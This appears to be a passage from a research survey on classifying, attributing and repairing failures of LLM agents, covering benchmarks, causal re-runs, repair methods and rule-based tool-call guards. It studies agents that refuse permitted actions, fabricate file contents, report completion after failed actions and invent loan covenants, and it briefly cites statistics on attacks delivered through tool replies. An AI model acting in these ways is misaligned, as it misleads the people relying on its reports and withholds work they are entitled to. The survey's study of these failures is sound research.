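Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that injected errors are easier to find. When GLM-5.2 read the whole trace and answered once, it found the right step in 69.7% of the Who&When Pro runs, compared with 17.9% of the Who&When runs. The two sets differ in other ways, so injection may not explain the whole gap.

The difference can be hard to see in a dataset that mixes both kinds of failure. AFTraj has 163 test failures, and Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier given only the current turn.

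| Failures | Classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 injected | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| 55 natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

Each was right on 82 failures, but on different ones. The gap between a judge's accuracy and a simple program's is

$$A_{\text{judge}} - A_{\text{program}} = G - L$$

where $G$ is the share of runs that only the judge gets right and $L$ is the share that only the program gets right. Here both are 46 out of 163, so the gap is zero. With more natural failures in the set, GPT-4.1 would have won easily. A developer whose agents fail naturally should therefore look at the second row of the table. (All the coding failures in AFTraj are injected, so some of the difference may come from the subject.)

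The metric can also be misleading. The task in Aegis is to identify every faulty agent in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, a program that labels every agent as faulty scores 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. If only the exact set of faulty agents counts as correct, the program scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to its own data before using it. An injected fault must match a documented type of failure, people must confirm that it is real, and a program that knows only how the data were made must not be able to detect it easily. Runs with and without faults must also look statistically alike, and the labels must not depend on any detector. One of the two injected datasets failed because the edit left a mark that a program could detect perfectly. The other met the requirement about detectors, but the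 other four requirements were still undecided. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not count either dataset as evidence.

### Labels that restate the task

A label can also be predictable because the researchers derived it from the question. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) presents IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. Its error analysis sorts wrong answers into failures of domain knowledge, numerical reasoning, temporal reasoning and grounding in the supplied text. A fixed rule assigns these categories from the type and difficulty of the question, so a wrong answer to a numerical question, for example, counts as a numerical failure whatever the model did wrong.

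Pall says this openly, writing that the label "carries no information beyond which task and difficulty tier it occurred in". In terms of entropy, which measures how uncertain a value is,

$$H(\text{label} \mid \text{task type}, \text{difficulty}) = 0$$

The label depends only on the question's type and difficulty, so reading the answer cannot change it. Under this rule, the EBITDA mistake would count as a numerical failure, even though the agent divided correctly and its input was wrong because it misused a term.

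Scoring makes the problem worse. One DeepSeek model had 101 wrong answers under strict text matching, and the rule labelled 51 of them as failures of domain knowledge. When a small language model judged the answers by their meaning, only 8 of the 101 remained wrong, including 2 of the 51. A developer who trusted the first count might have spent time teaching the model about Indian regulation when most of these answers may only have needed a different format. The second count is also uncertain. Pall reviewed 174 answers on which this judge and another disagreed, and sided with this judge on only 43.1%.

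Labels of this kind are still useful as an index, because a developer can use them to find the questions the model gets wrong. Pall draws the main conclusions from how often the judge overturned a strict failure, not from the labels. Task type can also legitimately predict error type, since numerical questions give more opportunities for arithmetic mistakes. A sound test is to predict the labels from the question alone, then check whether annotators who read the answers ever choose different ones. If they never do, the labels add no information beyond what the question already provides.

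### Causal claims and re-runs

A claim that an agent failed because of step 3 depends on what would have happened if that step had been different, which a transcript can't show. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for such claims. The researcher restores the run to a saved state, changes only the part of the agent's history that supposedly caused the failure, lets the same agent continue, and compares the result with continuations from the original history.

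For a single step, the effect of the correction is

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid x_t,\, do(\text{correct step } t)) - P(\text{success} \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the saved state just before the step. Suppose the loan agent, restarted ten times from just before step 3, correctly refuses the loan in two runs. With the right ratio supplied, it refuses in nine. The estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is good evidence that step 3 mattered. One successful re-run would have been much weaker evidence, because the agent sometimes succeeds without any correction.

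Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other identified three. Some methods, including *Who&When Pro* and *AgenTracer*, re-run agents, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how often a restored run matched the original.

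Their own test shows that comparing restored copies only with each other can miss a fault. They saved 24 states of a simple program working with tools that failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, all 24 matched the original run.

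A category's share of failures depends partly on how often the test cases include it. In one set of successful attacks on agents, 84.9% arrived through replies from outside services, but 84.6% of all the labelled test cases delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that this route is more dangerous than the alternative. The same caution applies to any table of error types, since a benchmark made up mostly of calculations will produce many calculation errors.

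Researchers who label transcripts can reply that many labels are not causal claims. "The agent approved the loan before checking the owners" describes the order of events, and a re-run would add nothing. Re-running may also be impossible if a website has changed or the provider has retired the model. If the agent has already recorded an approval in the bank's system, editing the agent's history does not undo that record. The proposed standard allows for some of these difficulties by accepting a judge that researchers have validated on a representative set of re-run cases. The replay test involved no language model, and the differences it found never changed the final grade, so nobody yet knows how much an imperfect restoration matters in practice.

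### What agreement proves

The kappas of nearly 0.9 for MAST and AgentRx are evidence that people can apply the definitions consistently, although the samples were small. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because annotators who read the same incomplete record can all make the same mistake.

Suppose three reviewers of the loan memo all blame step 3 on a wrong definition of available cash. Their kappa would be 1 even if the real cause was that the document tool had not returned the cash-flow statement. A re-run with the correct definition would expose their mistake, because the agent still could not calculate the ratio.

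A model and a person can make the same mistake, especially if the model learned from that person's labels. Two annotators applying Pall's rule would always agree, because neither would need to read the answer.

Reviewers can also agree on a broad label because it hides differences that matter for repair. Wang and colleagues applied MAST's "incorrect verification" label to 44 runs and traced the errors to five types of origin, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 garbled handoffs between agents. Reviewers could agree on the label in every case and still not know whether the checker should have looked for a source, reconsidered a decision or reread the user's request.

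Low agreement is easier to interpret when annotators give reasons. In TraceElephant, the first round of independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Disagreement of that size could mean that the definition is vague and the codebook needs improving, that the record is incomplete and better logs are needed, or that two steps both contributed and the benchmark should accept either answer.

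### Checks to report

A sound error study should report:

- What the annotators saw, including whether they had the agents' inputs and tool results, and how many runs ended in a software fault.
- Agreement on each error type before any discussion, with the number of traces and the share of cases in which experts defended different answers.
- How well a simple program predicts the labels from the task type, the position of a step or the text of one step, and how the judge does on the cases that the program gets wrong.
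- Separate results for injected and natural failures.
- How often each error type also occurs in successful runs, and how many tasks gave the agent an opportunity to make it.
- For any causal claim, repeated re-runs of a sample with and without the correction, and how often an unchanged re-run matched the original.

Most of these checks need no new experiments. Xu and Gao's tests work with existing labels, and a search for crashes like the one in Who&When needs only the raw logs. Re-runs cost more, so a team could start with the error types it plans to spend money fixing.

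## Experiments that use error types to repair agents

A correct label is useful to a developer only if it helps to fix the agent. To test this, researchers have to allow for luck, because an agent that fails a task may pass it on the next try without any repair. If each rerun succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent reruns succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a previously failed task on each independent rerun, it has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three reruns. A repair method that allows three attempts would therefore seem to fix about 27% of such failures even if its advice were useless, so the comparison group needs the same number of attempts. To find out whether the *type* of error matters, researchers also need a group that gets general advice, such as "check your work", at the same step.

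### Feedback on the decisive error

*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a taxonomy with a repair method. Its AgentErrorTaxonomy sorts errors by the part of the agent where they occur.

| Module | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Hallucination, failed retrieval, over-simplification | Forgetting places already visited |
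| Reflection | Misjudged progress, misread outcome | Misjudging how much of the task is done |
| Planning | Inefficient plan, ignored constraint | Choosing an impossible action |
| Action | Wrong format, wrong parameter, misaligned action | Writing a command with invalid syntax |
| System | Step limit, tool failure, environment fault | Running out of steps |

They labelled 200 failed traces: 100 from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game), 50 from WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 50 from GAIA (questions that require several tools). The repair method, AgentDebug, has three stages:

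1. A language model checks every step of the failed run for errors.
2. It picks the critical error, the one that led to the failure, and explains its cause.
3. It writes feedback on that error, and the agent tries again. The cycle can repeat.

In the loan review, the model should flag all four errors and then pick the use of EBITDA as the critical one. Its feedback might be to deduct tax and investment before calculating the ratio. None of the five modules has a category for a misused term, so this advice would have to come from the model's explanation of the error rather than the label.

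AgentDebug found the right step 17% more accurately than the strongest alternative, and scored 24% higher on a stricter measure that required the whole diagnosis to be correct. Its feedback raised task success by up to 26% in relative terms, which would turn 50 successes into 63. The conference version, *AgentDebug* (2026), adds a small model trained to diagnose failures. This model detected errors better than GPT-4.1.

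The gain in task success alone does not show that the error types helped, because the feedback also includes the error's location and some advice, and the agent gets another try. *AgentDebugX*, a later toolkit by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, diagnoses the root cause of a failure over several turns, but it also ends with a rerun. To credit the diagnosis with any success, a developer would have to compare reruns that received a diagnosis with reruns that did not.

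Some repairs may only require knowing where an error occurred. *AgenTracer* trains a model to find the failing step, and feedback from that model improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

### Targeted repair and plain reruns

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between repair and plain reruns. The study ran three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks and kept the 536 runs that failed. It then reduced MAST's failure modes to four symptoms and matched each to a repair signal.

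| Symptom | Example | Repair signal |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task constraint | The answer has the wrong format | Name the constraint and the conflicting behaviour, and ask for an alternative that complies |
| Repeated or stalled progress | The agent retries with no new inputs | Point to the repetition and the unfinished goal, and ask for an action that makes progress |
| Unresolved runtime problem | The agent carries on after a timeout | Describe the problem and require the agent to resolve it first |
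| Mismatch between plan, action and outcome | The agent reports completion after a failed action | Set out all three and ask for a decision that reconciles them |

Simple rules flag steps that may show one of these symptoms, and a language model confirms or rejects each flag. Neither has access to the correct answer. The software then restarts the run and replays the recorded model and tool responses up to the flagged step, so the agents reach it with the same history as before. There it adds the repair instruction and lets the run continue live.

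| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Full rerun after self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Full rerun without advice | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Symptom-based advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

One targeted repair fixed nearly three times as many failures as up to three plain reruns. It did better in all three frameworks, by 8 to 21 percentage points.

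It is less clear how the methods compare at equal compute. Luan and colleagues recorded 1,328 model calls for 108 targeted repairs, or about 12 per repair, and 1,021 calls for 37 repairs by plain reruns, or about 28 per repair. But the second count looks too low. Plain reruns failed to repair 499 runs after three attempts each, which is at least 1,497 attempts, more than the number of recorded calls. Either many attempts crashed before calling a model or the log is incomplete. If calls are missing, plain reruns used more calls than were logged, and targeted repair has a larger advantage. Luan and colleagues do not treat the comparison as matched for compute.

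The experiment also can't separate the effect of the symptom label from that of choosing the right step, because targeted repair used both and the control methods used neither. A better test would compare general advice, the right label and a wrong label, each given at the same suspicious step.

The label may have contributed less than the step and the evidence. Human annotators found an average of 2.8 of the four symptoms in each failure, so the labels did little to distinguish failures. The published instruction to revise the step also has the same wording for every symptom, apart from the inserted symptom names and evidence from the trace. The self-reflection and critic methods received only the failed run's final answer, and the critic's advice was the same text each time. A free-form diagnosis based on the whole trace might have done as well as the four labels.

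Some apparent repairs were also lucky guesses. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The pages the agents retrieved did not contain the necessary records. On a plain rerun, the agents gave the correct answer, 30%, with a note that they had relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator counted this unsupported answer as a repair.

Successful runs can also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. This matters in deployment, where the software would have to decide whether to intervene before anyone knew whether a run would fail. The repair test covered only known failures, so it did not measure how often a false alarm would cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

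*REFLECT* also uses repair to test the diagnosis. It replays a failed run with a correction specific to the suspected error. If the run then succeeds, it uses that result to refine its estimate of which step caused the failure.

### Changes to the environment

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and change the tools and data around it. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the attribution dataset of that name, sampled 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks covering airline bookings, shop orders, file handling, customer records and medical records. It used 30 tasks from each to study failures and kept the other 20 for evaluation.

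The researchers divided every task into subtasks and labelled the first subtask that failed. For example, they split "Change the reservation" into deciding whether the airline's rules allow the change and making the change. An agent that misapplies a rule needs a different repair from one that calls the booking tool incorrectly. They derived six failure modes from 142 failed traces.

| Failure | Change to the environment |
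|---|---|
| The agent does not find all the data it needs | Show it more of the surrounding data |
| It misunderstands its position, such as which folder it is in | Report every change of position |
| It makes a mistake when comparing or ranking results | Do common calculations inside the tools |
| It breaks a domain rule or refuses a permitted action | Have the environment check the rule |
| It does not follow the user's instructions | None |
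| It runs out of turns or tokens | Bundle tool calls that usually follow one another |

On the evaluation tasks, these changes raised the average success rates of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 by 6.7% to 12.5% and cut the cost of running the models by 7.1% to 17.7%. All three models are now old. Song and colleagues compared the same agents with and without the changes, on tasks they had not used to design the changes, which is an important strength of the study. The size of the gain is still uncertain because there were only 100 evaluation tasks per model. The overall figures also combine several changes, so they do not show how well each one fixed the failure it was meant to fix.

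This approach suits the loan review because the bank knows its own rules. A tool that calculated the coverage ratio from the bank's formula would have prevented the EBITDA error, even if the agent misunderstood the term. A loan system that blocked approvals until ownership had been checked would have caught the process error. Neither would have stopped the agent from crediting managers with lower defaults or citing a covenant that did not exist.

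### Prompts rewritten from past errors

Some errors are hard to anticipate, so another approach is to add to the agent's instructions as it works. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) examined over 1.5 million lines of logs and found that agents often ignored help they had already been given. In more than 70 cases, an agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options. Other agents made up the contents of a file they could not read, or confused Eulerian and Hamiltonian paths in graph theory.

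When an agent makes an error or finishes a subtask, SCOPE adds a guideline to its instructions:

1. A language model reads the trace and writes two possible guidelines.
2. It selects the better one.
3. It decides whether the guideline applies only to the current task or to later tasks as well.
4. It merges overlapping or contradictory guidelines among those it keeps for later.

SCOPE also keeps two versions of the instructions, one favouring efficiency and the other thoroughness. It raised the success rate from 14.2% to 38.6% on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, and from 32.7% to 57.0% on GAIA's 165 tasks. ACE, another method that learns from earlier runs, reached 23.7% on HLE and 38.2% on GAIA.

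A breakdown of the GAIA result shows where the gain came from.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original, fixed instructions | 32.7% |
| With written guidelines | 37.6% |
| With sorting, selection and merging as well | 46.1% |
| With two versions of the instructions in parallel | 57.0% |

SCOPE's largest single gain, 10.9 points, came from the second version of its instructions, and a task counted as solved if either version succeeded. Pei and colleagues also gave every method two runs per task and required only one success. If each version had two runs, SCOPE had four chances to the other methods' two; the comparison is fairer if the versions shared the two runs. Either way, a user usually doesn't know which answer is right, and so couldn't reliably pick the successful one.

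The other 13.3 points (22 tasks) are better evidence that guidelines help. They are still weak evidence that error types help, because the guidelines are free text and 61% of them suggest a better method instead of correcting an error.

### A formal check on every tool call

Process errors have the best-tested remedy. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, turn a written manual into rules that a program applies to each tool call before it runs. The rules use temporal logic. For a loan $x$, two of the bank's rules might be:

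$$\neg\,\text{approve}(x)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{owners checked}(x) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{F}\,\text{decision recorded}(x)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so the agent must not approve the loan until it has checked the owners, and if it never checks them, it must never approve the loan. $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", so the agent must record a decision before it finishes. Without this second rule, an agent could comply by doing nothing. Separate constraints cover the inputs to a call, such as the class of a flight.

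One language model translates the manual into these rules, while another uses the manual to write sample traces and marks each as compliant or not. A program applies the rules to the traces and reports any disagreement with the marks, and the models revise the rules or the marks. A further analysis of the finished rules identifies which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the agent closer to finishing.

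When the agent proposes a forbidden call, MENTOR blocks it, quotes the rule and suggests a call that would help. In the loan review, it would have stopped the approval at step 4 and told the agent to look up the owners first. If a model's token probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can also set the probability of forbidden calls to zero as the model writes.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. The table gives results for two commercial models on four manuals from the MANTRA benchmark, which the same team had built or adapted.

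| Manual | GPT-5.4 mini, without → with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5, without → with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch, a video game | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Shop orders | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline bookings | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Each manual has only 43 to 57 tasks, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but all eight go in the same direction.

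Comparisons with other guards suggest that agents need to be told how to proceed when a call is blocked. Gemma 4 passed 51% of the operations manual tasks without a guard, 72% with MENTOR and 28% with DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call. Agents often kept repeating a blocked call because the other guards did not tell them what to do instead. AgentSpec used rules produced by MENTOR's translation process but gave less guidance. With AgentSpec, Gemma 4 passed 62% of the operations tasks and 19% of the shop tasks, compared with 72% and 40% with MENTOR.

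MENTOR checks tool calls but not what the agent writes, so it would miss an invented covenant in a memo or an unauthorised promise to a customer. It also depends on how well the manual is translated into rules. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for the translation and found that compliance dropped with weaker models. Even with a strong model, agreement on the sample traces does not prove that the rules capture the whole manual.

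### Lessons that do not transfer

It is easier to repair an agent's failure than to prevent its next one. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of saving lessons: a memory of reasoning strategies, a written skill document, and guidance that the surrounding software supplies for each task. The agents started with no saved experience and learned only from failed runs. The ten models attempted tasks that they had already failed three times.

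After each round of learning, agents retried the tasks they had just failed. The researchers also tested them on new tasks. The saved lessons helped agents complete some of the original tasks but rarely produced lasting gains on the new ones, and sometimes lowered performance there. Extending the learning to 800 household tasks did not close the gap between original and new tasks. The finance agent's new rules for ambiguous terms also helped far more on the original questions than on the held-out ones.

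The researchers read the saved lessons and found four kinds of mistake. The table shows the share of updates with each kind in customer-service tasks, for two models that used the third method of saving lessons.

| Mistake | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting an action that contributed to the failure | Praising an exhaustive search that used up the budget | 27.9% | 31.7% |
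| Blaming the wrong cause | Taking filters on the wrong category page as proof of having reached the right one | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Dropping a condition or overstating certainty | Saving a tip about starting new searches as a rule for every results page | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| Giving a harmful instruction | Escalating a case after three failed explanations, even if repairs remain | 32.6% | 26.8% |

A wrong diagnosis becomes harmful when the agent saves it as an instruction and follows it on later tasks. In the loan review, an agent could conclude that its EBITDA calculation was correct because the ratio cleared the bank's minimum. If it then saved the rule "divide EBITDA by the yearly payments", it would repeat the terminology error on every later loan.

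The agents were not told that the runs they were learning from had failed, which made diagnosis unusually hard. But better diagnosis did not solve the problem. When the researchers told the agents the outcome and gave them other feedback, performance on new tasks improved only slightly. The researchers also tried keeping only the lessons they had checked by hand. This improved results on the original tasks in all five combinations of model, method and task set. In four of the five, however, the agents did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons, because the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

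Learning from successful runs helped more than learning from failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent can copy a complete procedure from a success but learns only what to avoid from a failure. The comparison is imperfect because the successes came from tasks the agent had already passed three times, so the two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty.

The skill-document method was more stable than the other two, possibly because it kept only changes that improved results on a separate set of tasks. A developer could apply the same test before adding any rule to an agent's instructions.

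### Remedies for the four error types

Chang's causal cases come closest to testing whether a label helps, because models corrected far more errors when told which bias they had missed than when asked a general question. Models got one more try in both cases, so the extra information probably explains most of the difference.

Most other experiments test a remedy but not the error label used to choose it. One example is MAST's trials on ChatDev, where adding a check against the user's goal raised the success rate. Practical guides make recommendations that go beyond the evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends grounding mechanisms for hallucinations, and better prompts and worked examples for reasoning errors. In the table, "tested" means that researchers compared results with and without the remedy.

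| Error type | Remedy | Status | Evidence or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal misidentification | Name the missed bias and ask again | Tested without tools | Chang's hints worked far better than a general question |
| Causal misidentification | Provide statistical tools | Tested in simulation | Four basic tools raised accuracy in *Causal Discovery Bench* |
| Causal misidentification | Require a comparison of similar cases before a recommendation | Only proposed | Follows from the loan review |
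| Terminology misuse | Check each query against the company's definitions | Tested | Correct handling of requests nearly doubled in *AgentOnto* |
| Terminology misuse | Have a tool apply the policy's formula | Only proposed | Song and colleagues moved calculations into tools, but to prevent mistakes in comparing and ranking |
| Process error | Check every tool call against the manual and suggest the next step | Tested | Anand and colleagues found gains on every manual in the table above |
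| Process error | Reveal one step at a time | Tested, with mixed results | Agents followed more of the procedure, but the larger models gave fewer correct answers |
| Hallucinated reasoning | Make the agent choose from retrieved entries | Tested for medical codes | Non-existent codes almost disappeared, but many wrong choices remained |
| Hallucinated reasoning | Check every claim in a report against its sources | Only proposed | One form of the grounding that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends |
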